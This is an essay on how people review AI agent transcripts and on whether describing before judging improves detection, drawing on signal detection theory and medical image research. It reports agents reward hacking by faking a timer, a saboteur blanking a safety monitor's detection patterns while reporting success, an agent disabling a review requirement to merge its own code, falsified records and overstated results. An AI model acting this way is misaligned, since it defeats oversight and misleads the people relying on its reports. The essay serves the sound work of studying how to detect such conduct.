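# Describing before judging in human review of AI agent transcripts

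## How people review agent transcripts, and how detection is measured

An AI agent is an AI model that works on a task over many steps, using tools such as a shell for running commands, a browser or an email account. Each run leaves a transcript, an ordered record of the instructions, the model's messages, its tool calls, their results and any visible reasoning. People read some of these transcripts to find misbehaviour. Under one proposal, describe-before-judge, the reviewer first writes a factual account of what the agent did and only then labels the conduct safe or harmful. This is meant to help reviewers notice subtle misbehaviour, meaning an unauthorised or harmful act that looks like ordinary work or is visible only when someone compares several steps.

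No published trial appears to have tested describing before judging with people reading agent transcripts. The evidence comes from neighbouring fields, such as medical record review and accident investigation, and from experiments with AI models as the readers. To weigh this evidence, readers need to know how transcript review works and how to tell whether a reviewer who flags more is actually detecting more problems.

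### Who reads transcripts, and why

Organisations that test models do much of the reading. *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), points out that two agents that complete the same share of tasks may differ in how often they take disruptive actions or misreport their progress. UK AISI's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has built AI tools that search transcripts for agents cheating on its tests, according to its *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*.

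AI companies also review transcripts because they use agents for their own engineering and safety research, and a model with aims of its own could exploit that access. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a 2026 study from GovAI, a research institute on AI governance, describes the usual arrangement. After an agent finishes, another AI model, called a monitor, reads the transcript and scores how suspicious it is. Human reviewers then examine what the monitor flagged, judge whether it is concerning and decide what to do. People see only a small share of the transcripts. Tarre (2026) reported in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* that OpenAI's system had covered tens of millions of coding runs and had sent about 1,000 moderate alerts to human teams.

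Outsiders mostly don't know how well those human reviewers do. Companies test their monitoring with synthetic attacks, which are transcripts constructed to contain the kind of harm they fear. GovAI found that Anthropic publishes how often its monitors flag these transcripts, but not how often the transcripts get through the later filters to a person. OpenAI reports that its monitor flags everything its employees had flagged independently, but this shows little if employees notice only the obvious cases. GovAI wants companies to publish the share of synthetic attacks that reviewers escalate, out of those that reach them. Describing before judging is supposed to raise that share, but nobody outside the companies knows what the share is now.

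### What actually gets read

The first obstacle to reviewing transcripts is their length. For a case study of its own tests, UK AISI collected 6,390 transcripts by running nine models on 71 hacking exercises, ten times each. Most transcripts had between 100 and 800 messages, and many were longer than 10,000 words. At 250 words a minute, a 10,000-word transcript takes 40 minutes to read. If every transcript were that length, one person would need more than 4,000 hours to read them all, or about two years of full-time work.

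So the staff read a selection. They started with failed attempts from ten of the tasks and noted whatever seemed odd. Then they used message counts, keyword searches and an AI scanner to find out how common each oddity was. The scanner worked better on single messages than on whole transcripts. One model refused the task in at least 30% of its attempts. It sent its apologies through the tool meant for submitting answers, which it called 60,000 times in 710 attempts. With only a pass rate, all of this would have looked like lack of skill. The human readers were already describing more than judging, since they listed features and had no verdict to give, but they had no fixed form for the list. UK AISI names this first among the study's limitations. A tighter protocol would have had reviewers record whether each feature was present and how often it occurred.

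METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, built a dataset called MALT to test its monitors against known answers, mainly for reward hacking (getting a good score by exploiting the test in a way its designers did not intend) and sandbagging (deliberately doing worse than one can). MALT holds 10,919 transcripts from 21 models on 403 software and research tasks. Staff and contractors reviewed 2,690 of them, judging 1,014 harmless and finding some behaviour of interest in the other 1,676. Most of the 1,676 came from runs in which METR had instructed the model to misbehave. METR presumes the 8,229 unreviewed transcripts are harmless, but expects about 6% of those labels to be wrong.

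An error rate of 6% among the 8,229 transcripts labelled "benign" comes to roughly 490 transcripts, each containing a behaviour that nobody noticed. METR counted fewer than 190 examples of misbehaviour that models produced without being instructed to. If the 6% is about right, the unread part of MALT contains more spontaneous cases than the read part, though many may be mild, because METR also labels things like brute-forcing an answer. This is plausible given how METR found its natural cases. It looked for anomalous scores, searched for words like "cheating" and "exploit", and used models for some of the classifying, and then a person confirmed what turned up. A run with an ordinary score and none of those words was unlikely to be read by a person.

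The best evidence that human reading adds to automated auditing comes from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work and mixed them with two harmless ones. An automated auditing agent produced about 2,100 test transcripts and scored them for worrying behaviour. Bowman, who did not know which models were which, then had two hours to separate the saboteurs from the harmless models. The auditing agent's own report and average scores exposed only one saboteur. Its scores for individual transcripts were nearly always accurate for the other two, but averaging hid this because even the harmless models in this experiment behaved erratically. Bowman read the highest-scoring transcripts, found plain examples of sabotage and classified all five models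 correctly.

That is a good argument for having a person read transcripts, but much weaker evidence about how they should read them. One auditor judged five models, none of them trained to conceal anything, and some of the transcripts contained an explicit statement of intent to sabotage. Bowman also chose what to read by its score, so an automated score came before any human description of the facts. The same is true wherever reviewers work from a monitor's alerts, as they do in most of the company practice that GovAI describes.

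This division of labour is harder to maintain in larger incidents. In the summer of 2026, a large group of OpenAI's agents jointly hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, had six days on OpenAI's premises and about 1,300 extremely long transcripts. They delegated much of the analysis to what they call "often-unreliable AI agents". In roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, the agent had falsified parts of the record by making one command look like another, though the falsifications they saw were small. Describing such a transcript before judging it doesn't solve this problem, because even a careful description will repeat what was falsified.

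People will read only a sample of transcripts, so the choice of sample limits what they can find. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), a joint guide by the British and American institutes, METR and others, recommends picking transcripts of different lengths, runs that barely passed or failed, and runs that succeeded in suspiciously few steps. It also advises reading some transcripts in full and only the start and end of others, so that reviewers can cover more of them. Reading only the start and end is risky for detecting subtle misbehaviour, since a single bad command can appear anywhere.

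### What subtle misbehaviour looks like

In one example from MALT, an agent had to make a piece of GPU code run faster. It redefined Python's clock so that a real second registered as a millisecond, under a comment about a "tiny performance trick". The monitor, OpenAI's o4-mini, gave the run a suspicion score of 0, and its explanation was that the agent had optimised the code without "mocking timers". METR classes this as a failure to catch obvious behaviour. The behaviour is obvious to anyone who notices those lines, but they sit among what looks like a lot of honest optimisation.

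In the Anthropic audit, one saboteur was assigned to repair a safety monitor that kept running out of memory. It edited the functions that load the patterns for detecting deception and self-preservation so that they returned empty lists, then reported that the service was fixed. The edits might have stopped the crashes. A reader who only compared the report with the request would think the job was done, and would discover that the monitor no longer checks for anything only by asking what each edit did.

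Sometimes a sequence of actions is wrong even though no single step looks wrong. The research organisation Transluce examined a real coding session in a repository that required a reviewer's approval to merge new code. The agent switched the requirement off, merged its own work and switched the requirement back on. It had told the user only that it was merging. Changing and restoring a setting are both routine administration, and a reviewer who looks only at the final state of the repository finds the protection in place.

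A mismatch between two steps can be even harder to notice. In *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says*, Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka (2026) gave agents a calculator that occasionally returned wrong numbers. In one run it returned 5 for 2 × 3, and the agent used 6 instead, without calling the calculator again or mentioning the error. The only evidence of the override is the 5 in one step and the 6 in the next. The final answer was correct, so a check on outcomes scores the run as a success. Correcting a broken calculator is harmless, but a hospital would worry about an agent that silently overrides its instruments.

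Transluce found it difficult to catch agents that misled by leaving something out, for example by calling code ready to merge when the required review had never started. These cases are difficult because a reviewer has to go through the whole transcript to confirm that something is missing.

Transluce also estimated how often agents seriously misbehave in real use. In its 2026 study of 8,600 coding sessions, about 2% contained a severe case of the agent weakening or evading review of its work, and about 2% contained a severe case of the agent overselling its success to the user. An AI judge labelled the sessions, using instructions that the researchers had tuned to avoid false accusations. Almost half of the severe evasion cases came from one user, so the figures are rough, but they suggest a rate on the order of 20 harmful transcripts in every 1,000.

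### Hits, false alarms and the threshold

A reviewer reads those 1,000 transcripts, of which 20 are harmful and 980 harmless, and flags some and passes the rest. The hit rate, H, is the share of harmful transcripts that the reviewer flags, and the false alarm rate, F, is the share of harmless transcripts flagged. Precision is the share of flagged transcripts that are harmful, so lower precision means more of the follow-up work is wasted.

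Suppose reviewer A has a hit rate of 60% and a false alarm rate of 5%, while reviewer B has rates of 80% and 15%. B finds 16 of the 20 harmful transcripts, a third more than A's 12, so B looks better if we count only the harmful transcripts found. But B also flags 147 of the 980 harmless transcripts, while A flags 49. As a result, about 20% of A's flags are correct, compared with about 10% of B's.

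Which of them is better at telling harmful from harmless? Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study perception and diagnosis, answers this by separating two things that the hit rate mixes together. It assumes that each transcript leaves the reviewer with some degree of suspicion. Across many transcripts these degrees form two overlapping bell curves, one for harmless transcripts and one, further along, for harmful ones. The reviewer flags whatever lies above a certain point. Discrimination is the distance between the two curves, and the threshold is the point where the reviewer starts flagging. One can estimate both from H and F:

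d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle, so z(0.5) = 0 and z(0.05) ≈ −1.64. A d′ of 0 means the reviewer is guessing, and larger values mean the reviewer is better at telling transcripts that should be flagged from those that shouldn't. The value of c is positive for a reviewer who flags only on strong suspicion and negative for one who flags readily.

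For A, d′ = 0.25 + 1.64 ≈ 1.9. For B, d′ = 0.84 + 1.04 ≈ 1.9. The two discriminate equally well and differ only in threshold, with c at about 0.7 for A and 0.1 for B. A could match B's results by choosing to flag more. For comparison, the table also includes a reviewer C, who has B's hit rate and A's false alarm rate.

| Reviewer | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Harmful found (of 20) | Harmless flagged (of 980) | Precision | d′ | c |
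|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 5% | 12 | 49 | 20% | 1.9 | 0.7 |
| B | 80% | 15% | 16 | 147 | 10% | 1.9 | 0.1 |
| C | 80% | 5% | 16 | 49 | 25% | 2.5 | 0.4 |

Only the change from A to C improves a reviewer's ability to tell misbehaviour from harmless activity. Writing out an agent's actions one by one before judging them could make people more suspicious without making them more perceptive. It could also make them more forgiving, if every step sounds reasonable once it is written down. A study in which describers find more misbehaviour therefore needs to report how many harmless transcripts they flagged before it can show that they discriminate better. A lower threshold may well be worth having, and if missing one saboteur is worse than a hundred wasted follow-ups, B is the reviewer to hire. But an organisation can get a lower threshold by asking reviewers to flag more transcripts,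 without paying for hours of writing.

Overall accuracy does not help either. A labels 94% of the 1,000 transcripts correctly and B labels 85%, but someone who passed every transcript without reading any would label 98% correctly.

Precision can mislead because it depends on how rare the harmful cases are. Experiments often use about as many harmful transcripts as harmless ones, since otherwise most of the reading would be wasted. In such a sample, A's precision would be 92%, even though A's ability would be the same. H, F and d′ carry over from an experiment to practice much better, provided the harmful transcripts are equally hard to spot in both and reviewers do not change their habits when harm is rare.

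When a reviewer gives a graded score instead of a yes or no, one can compute the hit and false alarm rates at every possible threshold. The usual summary is the AUC, the area under the curve of hit rate against false alarm rate. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful transcript gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is chance performance and 1 is perfect discrimination. Under the bell-curve assumptions, a d′ of 1.9 corresponds to an AUC of about 0.91.

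METR's best AI monitors reached an AUC of 0.96 for reward hacking and 0.91 for sandbagging on the reviewed part of MALT. Someone must still choose a threshold, and METR estimated that its researchers could cope with a false alarm rate of only about 5% during an evaluation. At that rate, the best monitors caught 87% of the reward hacking and 78% of the sandbagging. The sandbagging result gives a d′ of 2.4, noticeably more than the 1.9 that an AUC of 0.91 would suggest. The bell curves that d′ assumes are only an approximation, and probably a poor one for monitors whose scores bunch together at 0 and 10, as METR found they often do. METR also warns that many of its prompted examples are easy to spot, so real saboteurs might do considerably better against the same monitors.

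All of these measures except precision require a list of every harmful transcript, including those nobody flagged, and no such list exists in ordinary work. Dubois and colleagues recommend that people also check a sample of the transcripts an automated scanner passed over, without seeing the scanner's output. The alternative is to plant harmful transcripts, as the companies do with synthetic attacks, though these may not resemble real ones.

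### Agreement between reviewers

Where no answer key exists, researchers often ask instead whether two reviewers agree. Raw agreement flatters them, since two people who both pass nearly everything will agree nearly always. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the two raters would agree if each assigned labels at random, but at their usual rates. A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect.

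Correcting for chance can greatly change an agreement score. In *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026), two experts labelled the actions of phone-operating agents as safe, unsafe or botched, with 85.0% agreement and a kappa of 0.75. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), scientists judged whether individual criticisms in human-written peer reviews were correct. They agreed 84.7% of the time, but kappa was only 0.12. The formula implies chance agreement of about 40% in the first case and 83% in the second, where nearly all the scientists judged nearly all the criticisms correct. The same judgements scored 0.81 on Gwet's AC1, a coefficient that is less sensitive to lopsided labels. A low kappa on rare events may therefore mean that reviewers disagree about the cases that matter, or only that there were few such cases to agree on. Transcript review has the same problem, since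 perhaps 2% of cases are harmful.

Agreement on agent transcripts can be poor even when the questions are simple. For *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), paid annotators read conversations between AI agents and answered four yes-or-no questions about how one agent had tried to influence the other. On the 53 transcripts with two annotators, the pair agreed on 68% of answers, with a kappa of 0.27. The questions were part of the problem. When asked whether an agent had offered to change its proposal, annotators stopped counting offers once the other agent had said no, while the automatic scorer counted an offer at any point. An annotator and the scorer could therefore have described the conversation in the same way and still given different answers. Adeniji and colleagues found a similar weakness when they compared automatic labels with human review. The labels for whether an agent had verified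 its work were the least reliable, with a kappa of 0.29, and the detector behind them counted only repeated tool calls as verification.

Kappa also doesn't measure whether reviewers are right. If two reviewers both miss the altered clock in METR's example, that counts as agreement.

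## What counts as describing before judging

The one fixed requirement of describing before judging is that the factual account comes before any verdict. This account, called the description, states who did what to what, when and with what result. Another person could check each statement against the transcript. The verdict is the label or score for whether the conduct was acceptable. Reviewers reach it by applying a policy, which is the stated rule for what agents may do.

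People who rate other people already describe before they judge. Many employers run assessment centres, where candidates work through simulated parts of a job. According to Thornton, Rupp and Hoffman's *Simulation Exercises*, assessors observe what candidates do, classify the behaviour and rate the candidates on that basis. *Rating with the FINCODA barometer*, a guide from the Hamburg online university HOOU for people who rate students or employees, divides the work into observing, recalling, classifying and evaluating. Raters first note "who, when, what". Later, according to HOOU's *Using the O R C E Method*, they sort the notes under the qualities they are rating and score from them. So the order is workable, though neither guide is evidence that it catches more. Assessors also need notes because they see a live exercise only once, while transcript reviewers can reread.

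### Choices the rule leaves open

Two organisations could adopt this rule and end up with quite different procedures, most visibly in the form of the description. In a free narrative, the writer describes the run in prose and chooses what to include. A list of events gives each action with its step number, which makes it quick to check, but the reader has to notice that step 40 contradicts step 12. With a form that has fixed fields, reviewers answer the same questions about every transcript, such as who received each message. These forms can also be mixed. Reviewers of hospital deaths, for example, combine written comments with scores.

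Nagarajan, Panesar and colleagues (2026) tried two of these forms in *Write Once, Check Many*, with AI models as the writers. The models wrote ledgers, which describe what happened without giving a verdict, so that a later reader can judge from them. Each ledger was either a chronological narrative or a form with seven headings. Under one heading, the writer compares the addresses, account numbers and other identifiers that the agent used with those established elsewhere in the transcript. If there is nothing to compare, the writer enters "not established". This is useful because a missing fact is easy to overlook in prose, and here the writer has to look for it. Fixed headings don't guarantee detail, though. In one example, the model filling in the form summarized ten purchases in one line and left out the amount that a spending rule depended on.

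The writer of a description may or may not know the policy. A policy-blind description comes from someone who has not yet seen the rule to be applied, so they can't slant the facts towards a conclusion under it. The organisation can also reuse the description when its rules change. However, the writer may leave out the facts needed to apply the rule. It is also hard to keep human reviewers blind to the policy. Professional reviewers know roughly what the company forbids, and a reviewer who opens a transcript because a monitor flagged it has already seen a preliminary judgement.

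It also matters whether reviewers can rewrite the description after reaching a verdict. If they can, a reviewer who decides that the agent was harmless may delete a line that suggests otherwise, and nobody will know it existed. Software can prevent this by saving the description before it shows the verdict box and accepting later corrections only as dated additions. Reviewers still need a way to make corrections because they may notice factual mistakes only while judging.

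The judge may have access to the transcript or only to the description. In the experiments of Nagarajan and colleagues, the judge sees the policy and the ledger but never the transcript, so no later check can recover what the writer left out. A judge who can return to the transcript can use the description more like an index, and omissions do less damage if the judge does go back to it. Nagarajan and colleagues want a person to review the original transcript before any decision with serious consequences.

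If one person writes the description and another judges, an organisation can control what each of them knows. A lone reviewer can write first and open the policy afterwards, but can't forget the transcript and can hardly avoid forming an opinion while reading it. For that reviewer, the rule governs only what goes on paper and in what order. It can't stop someone from deciding in the first minute that the agent is guilty and writing up the facts to match. An organisation would probably try the cheapest version first, in which a single reviewer knows the policy and keeps the transcript open. That version is very different from the experiments with models, in which a writer that hasn't seen the policy hands a ledger to a separate judge.

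### Reasons, checklists, summaries and quotations

Many review forms ask for a label and then a reason. The reason may include a fact that would also belong in a description, as in "Unsafe: the agent sent company data to a third party." But a reason only has to support the label, so the reviewer can leave out evidence against it, and a reviewer who picked "safe" has little to write. A reason and a short description can look identical on the finished form, so distinguishing them requires a record of when the reviewer wrote each part.

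Checklist items can require either descriptions or judgments. A reviewer who answers "Did the agent contact anyone without authorisation?" is making a small judgment, and a "no" leaves little for anyone to check. "List every recipient of every message" requires a description. UK AISI's case study lacked a tighter protocol, which would count as description if reviewers had to record things like repeated tool calls, but not if they had to record things like carelessness.

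A summary is harder to tell apart from a description, since it can also come without a verdict. But a good summary only has to keep the gist, which usually doesn't include an unauthorised side action. Nagarajan and colleagues gave the same model two sets of instructions, both of which told it not to judge. When they asked for a concise factual summary of each run, a judge model working from the summaries reached an AUC of 0.743 on rules that each forbid one kind of action. When they asked for every action with its targets, identifiers and amounts, the AUC was 0.882, about the same as when the judge read the full transcripts. Length explains part of the gap, because the detailed accounts had a much higher limit. When that limit was cut to 1,600 tokens (word fragments), closer to the limit for summaries, most of the accounts broke off in the middle of an action and the AUC fell to 0.818.

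A list of suspicious quotations has a different weakness. The quotations are exact, but the reviewer chose them because they looked suspicious, and so has already judged every line of the transcript. Some AI monitors work this way, selecting excerpts for a second model to score. This method could easily miss the agent that briefly switched off a review requirement to merge its own work, since none of its commands stands out as suspicious.

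### Words that describe and judge at once

Even a reviewer who wants to record only facts has to choose words, and many natural choices also express a judgement. Philosophers call the concepts behind such words thick concepts, which evaluate and substantially describe at the same time, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts*. Someone who calls a killing "murder", for example, both describes and condemns it. Thin concepts, such as good, wrong and permissible, evaluate without much description. Bernard Williams, who introduced the term "thick concept" in 1985, described these concepts as both "action-guiding" and "guided by the world", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* recounts. Whether a thick concept applies depends on the facts, and when it does, that often gives someone a reason to act. Plausible examples from reports about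 agents include "leaked", "tampered", "concealed" and "fabricated".

Reviewers who describe before judging try to take the blame out and keep the facts, and philosophers have disagreed about whether this can be done. R. M. Hare, a British moral philosopher, thought it was possible at least in principle, since anyone who rejects the attitude in a word can switch to a neutral expression for the same thing. John McDowell argued against one version of this view. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reconstructs his argument, someone who didn't understand the sexual morality behind the word "chaste" could not predict which new cases its users would apply it to. If so, no neutral description covers exactly the things they call chaste.

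If McDowell is right, there may be no neutral definition of tampering that covers every case. But a reviewer doesn't need one, because they only have to describe a single act. They can write "redefined the clock so that a real second registered as a millisecond" without using the word "tampered". The problem is more serious for policy writers, who have to say in general what is forbidden.

Some phrases carry a less obvious judgment than "tampered". Every word in "removed the failing test" is factual if the transcript shows the failure and the deletion, but the phrase suggests that the agent deleted the test because it failed. That may be true, or the test may have covered a feature that the user wanted dropped. A description can give the sequence without suggesting a motive: the test failed at step 12, the agent deleted its file at step 14, and the remaining tests passed at step 15. It can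 add that the user had asked for a working build and had not mentioned deleting tests.

A description can include motive. Williams seems to have taken the word "thick" from Gilbert Ryle's "thick description", an account of what people do that includes their intentions and purposes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that such an account needn't evaluate anything. The checkable way to describe an agent's motive is to report what it wrote about its purpose, as in "the agent wrote that the test was obsolete".

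"Bypassed the check" is worse, because it usually implies that the agent should have gone through the check. But an engineer who bypasses a broken sensor to keep a pump running may deserve praise. Many philosophers believe that thick concepts can shift between positive and negative in this way, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Thick Ethical Concepts*. A judge who reads only "bypassed the check" has to guess which kind of case it was. "Ran the deployment command with the option that skips the tests" at least shows which check the agent bypassed and how.

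"Emailed an outsider" depends on information that the transcript may not contain, even though it looks like a plain description. A reviewer can see that an address is outside the company's domain, but whether its owner is an outsider depends on contracts and working relationships. The company's lawyers probably use outside addresses, and a contractor who left last month may still have a company address.

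There is no sharp boundary between describing and judging, and philosophers don't agree on one either. It may be vague whether a word like "honest" is purely descriptive. In practice, reviewers can ask whether a colleague who disagrees about the verdict, and has the transcript open, would still accept the sentence. A colleague who thinks the deletion of a test file was legitimate would accept "Deleted the file at step 14" but would object to the verb in "Tampered with the tests".

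Searching for forbidden words is a poor substitute for this test. Nagarajan and colleagues used a filter that rejected any ledger with a line such as "PASS", "FAIL" or "final verdict", but it let through "Authorized: YES", which is a verdict on one action. When they removed lines like "Authorized: YES" from one set of ledgers, the judge's AUC fell by about 0.02, a weak sign that the judge had been relying on them.

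Neutral wording can also hide important facts. In Anthropic's audit, "edited the functions that load the detection patterns" would have been a true and neutral description of one act of sabotage, but a useless one, because it omits that the functions then returned empty lists. The remedy is to add the result rather than use a harsher verb. Leaving out who acted causes similar problems. Nagarajan and colleagues tested transcripts from a telecom service in which both customers and agents could change settings. The ledgers often failed to record who had made a change, which caused most of the false alarms under one rule.

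### Choosing which facts to record

A description that contains only true and neutral sentences still reflects judgement, because someone chose the sentences. A transcript with several hundred messages supports thousands of true statements, and a reviewer will write down only some of them. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen discussed this problem in *Description as choice* (1980). *Amartya Sen as a social and political theorist* (2023) explains his view that anyone who describes a complex reality has to choose categories and decide which issues to include. Sen's own books on India stress its traditions of public argument, partly because others had neglected them, though he knew they were only one strand of the country's history.

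A reviewer's choice of what to record is most obvious when they record that something is absent. "The closing message does not mention the second recipient" and "the closing message does not mention the weather" are both true and checkable. Nobody would write the second, and a reviewer who writes the first already thinks that recipients matter.

This also applies to policy-blind writers. They haven't seen the rule, but whoever wrote their instructions had to guess what future rules would be about. The form that Nagarajan and colleagues used has a heading for comparing identifiers, which is useful only if agents sometimes send things to the wrong place. Under another heading, the writer quotes the user's limits and lists the actions relevant to each. The writer doesn't judge whether the agent broke those limits, but deciding which actions are relevant already involves much of that judgement.

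The distinction between facts and values is not clean, but it is clear enough to work with. Reviewers can determine from the transcript whether the agent sent a file to a certain address, but whether that was acceptable also depends on the policy. Two people who disagree about the policy can still agree on the description.

Before anyone opens a particular transcript, an organisation can also decide what its description must include. For example, it might require a list of every action that changed something outside the agent's own workspace, with the recipients, amounts and files involved. This requirement reflects a view of where harm tends to occur, but it can't be influenced by a reviewer's impression of this agent. Reviewers who instead choose facts as they read may pick the ones that fit their first impression.

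### A supplier report, reviewed three ways

The following transcript is invented. An agent with access to a company's shared drive and email carries out a small office task.

| Step | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | The user asks the agent to send the third-quarter supplier report to Helen Marsh, the purchasing manager, and gives her email address. |
| 2 | The agent searches the shared drive and finds three versions of the report. |
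| 3 | The agent opens the newest version, which lists prices and payment terms for 31 suppliers. |
| 4 | The agent corrects the cover page, which still reads "second quarter", and saves the file. |
| 5 | The agent drafts a short cover note. |
| 6 | The agent emails the report to Marsh, with a copy to R. Voss at a firm named Halden Advisory. The email tool confirms two recipients. |
| 7 | The agent tells the user that it corrected the cover page and sent the report to Marsh. |

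In a real transcript, the file contents at step 3 might run to thousands of words, and the copied address would be one line in a tool call. A reviewer who goes straight to a verdict might write:

> Safe. The agent found the current report, fixed a mistake on the cover and sent it to Ms Marsh as requested.

This nearly paraphrases the agent's closing message. A more attentive reviewer might spot the copied address and flag the run without writing a description. The example only illustrates how a miss can happen and isn't evidence of how often misses happen.

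Now suppose that the reviewer has to describe first, but can do so in any form:

> The user asked the agent to send the third-quarter supplier report to Helen Marsh. The agent found the report on the shared drive, corrected its cover page and emailed it to her. It then told the user that it had sent the report.

Every sentence in the description is true, none contains a verdict, and the reviewer has followed the required order. But the description omits Voss, so a judge who sees only the description has no grounds for flagging the run, and one who can open the transcript has no particular reason to open it.

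A better description keeps each action together with its details and records what the reviewer looked for and did not find:

> In step 1, the user asks the agent to send the report to Helen Marsh, gives her address, and names no other recipient. In steps 2–4, the agent opens the newest of three versions, which contains prices and payment terms for 31 suppliers. It changes the quarter on the cover page and saves the file. In step 6, the agent sends Marsh the report in one email and copies R. Voss of Halden Advisory. The tool confirms two recipients. The source of Voss's address, which appears nowhere before step 6, is not established, nor is Voss's connection to the company. In step 7, the agent tells the user that it corrected the cover page and sent the report to Marsh. It does not mention Voss.

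This description doesn't call Voss an outsider or the email a leak, and the verdict still depends on the policy. One rule that Nagarajan and colleagues tested forbids emailing any address that doesn't appear in the user's messages, and the agent's email clearly violates that rule. To apply a rule against sending supplier prices outside the company without approval, the reviewer would first have to find out who Voss is and whether anyone had approved the copy. If Halden Advisory audits the company's purchasing and company rules require a copy for the auditor, the email was correct. The agent's closing message would still be incomplete, which a rule about honest reporting might or might not cover.

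The fuller description can also produce false alarms. Agents sometimes copy in a colleague for good reasons that the transcript doesn't show, so the same "not established" will also appear in descriptions of harmless runs. A judge who treats every such entry as suspicious will flag more runs without getting better at telling harmful runs from harmless ones.

Both descriptions came before the verdict, so the order can't explain why only one of them included Voss. The difference came from the requirement to list every recipient and trace every address. A reviewer who gave a verdict first, but also had to list every recipient on the form, would have had to look at the same line.

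## The argument for describing first, premise by premise

Since a detailed form could also work after a verdict, anyone who wants the description to come first has to explain why reviewers miss things and how an account written before the verdict would prevent it. The argument has four premises:

1. Reviewers miss misbehaviour because they skip steps or settle on a verdict early.
2. Having to describe a run makes them look at more of it and settle later.
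3. The description keeps the facts that matter.
4. The verdict then follows the description.

If all four are true, reviewers who describe first should be better at telling harmful transcripts from harmless ones. The premises form a chain, so modest failures compound. For example, suppose a reviewer would otherwise pass ten harmful transcripts. If describing makes the reviewer look properly at the decisive step in seven of them, the step gets into the description in five of those, and the reviewer flags four, then six are still missed, even though no link failed more than 30% of the time.

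### Why reviewers miss things

Radiologists, like transcript reviewers, search a lot of ordinary material for something that is usually absent. Kundel, Nodine and Carmody tracked the eye movements of clinicians searching chest X-rays for lung nodules, and divided their misses into three kinds, which *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception* calls search, recognition and decision errors. In a search error, the reader never looks at the nodule. In a recognition error, the reader looks at it briefly and moves on. In a decision error, the reader studies it and still doesn't report it.

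All three can happen with transcripts, but describing doesn't help equally with each.

| Kind of miss | What it could look like in a transcript | Could describing reach it? |
|---|---|---|
| Not looked at | The reviewer skims the email step and never reads the copied address. | Yes, if the form requires an entry for every action. |
| Looked at but not recognised | The reviewer reads the line that redefines the clock and takes it for part of the optimisation. | Sometimes. Having to say what the line does may expose it, if the reviewer can read the code. |
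| Recognised but dismissed | The reviewer sees that the agent switched off a review requirement and decides that this is routine administration. | Only if writing the fact down changes how the reviewer weighs it. |

In Kundel and Nodine's early work, about 30% of misses were search errors, 25% were recognition errors and 45% were decision errors, according to *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation*. So in about 70% of cases, the reader had looked at the nodule and missed it anyway. The proportions change with the task. *What do we know about volumetric medical image interpretation?* cites work on chest CT scans that found few decision errors, and work on virtual flights through the colon in which readers almost never failed to look at the abnormality. The cutoff between recognition and decision errors is also rough. Kundel and Nodine set it at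 600 milliseconds of looking, but *From “satisfaction of search” to “subsequent search misses”* points out that some abnormalities take longer to recognise than others.

These figures fit poorly with premise 1, since skipping accounts for a minority of the misses. But a chest X-ray fits on one screen, while reviewers may read only parts of a long transcript, so search errors are probably more common in transcript review than in radiology. There seem to be no eye-tracking data to confirm this.

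Expertise doesn't protect people from recognition errors. In *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again*, 24 radiologists looked for nodules in lung scans. The researchers had put a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule, into the last case, and 83% of the radiologists didn't see it. Most of those who missed it had looked straight at it. They were looking for nodules, much as a reviewer may be looking for whatever the monitor flagged. This is a point in favour of describing, because a reviewer who has to account for every action isn't looking for just one thing.

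Words can also make people notice what is already in front of them. In *On the Difficulty of Noticing Obvious Features in Patient Appearance* (2000), medical students and experts diagnosed patients from photographs that clearly showed a key sign of the illness. Both groups gained about 20% in accuracy when the researchers gave them descriptions of the signs. A transcript reviewer, however, has to write the description and can only include what they have noticed. *Using Comprehensive Feature Lists to Bias Medical Diagnosis* (Kulatunga-Moruzi, Brooks and Norman, 2004) notes that clinicians routinely report fewer features than they later agree are present.

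### Rare targets and early verdicts

People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In the first experiment on this effect, Wolfe and colleagues cut the share of images that contained a target from 50% to 1%, and the miss rate rose from 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that trained radiologists and airport screeners show the effect too. If about 2% of transcripts are harmful, reviewers are working in the range where people start to miss many targets.

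However, rarity mainly changes people's threshold for reporting a target. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people were less willing to report one, with a very large standardised effect of −1.80. Their ability to tell images with a target from images without one did not reliably change. Instructing reviewers to flag more could counter this reluctance. The effect may also be weaker in transcript review than in the laboratory, because it was larger in experiments that told people after each image whether they had been right, and reviewers seldom find out what they missed.

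One leading theory of the rare-target effect, which Caruso and colleagues describe, separates how much evidence people need before calling something a target from how long they search before giving up. Describing first has a better chance of changing how long they search. A reviewer who has just read fifty harmless transcripts may give up early on the next one. If the form requires an entry for every action, stopping early will leave some entries blank.

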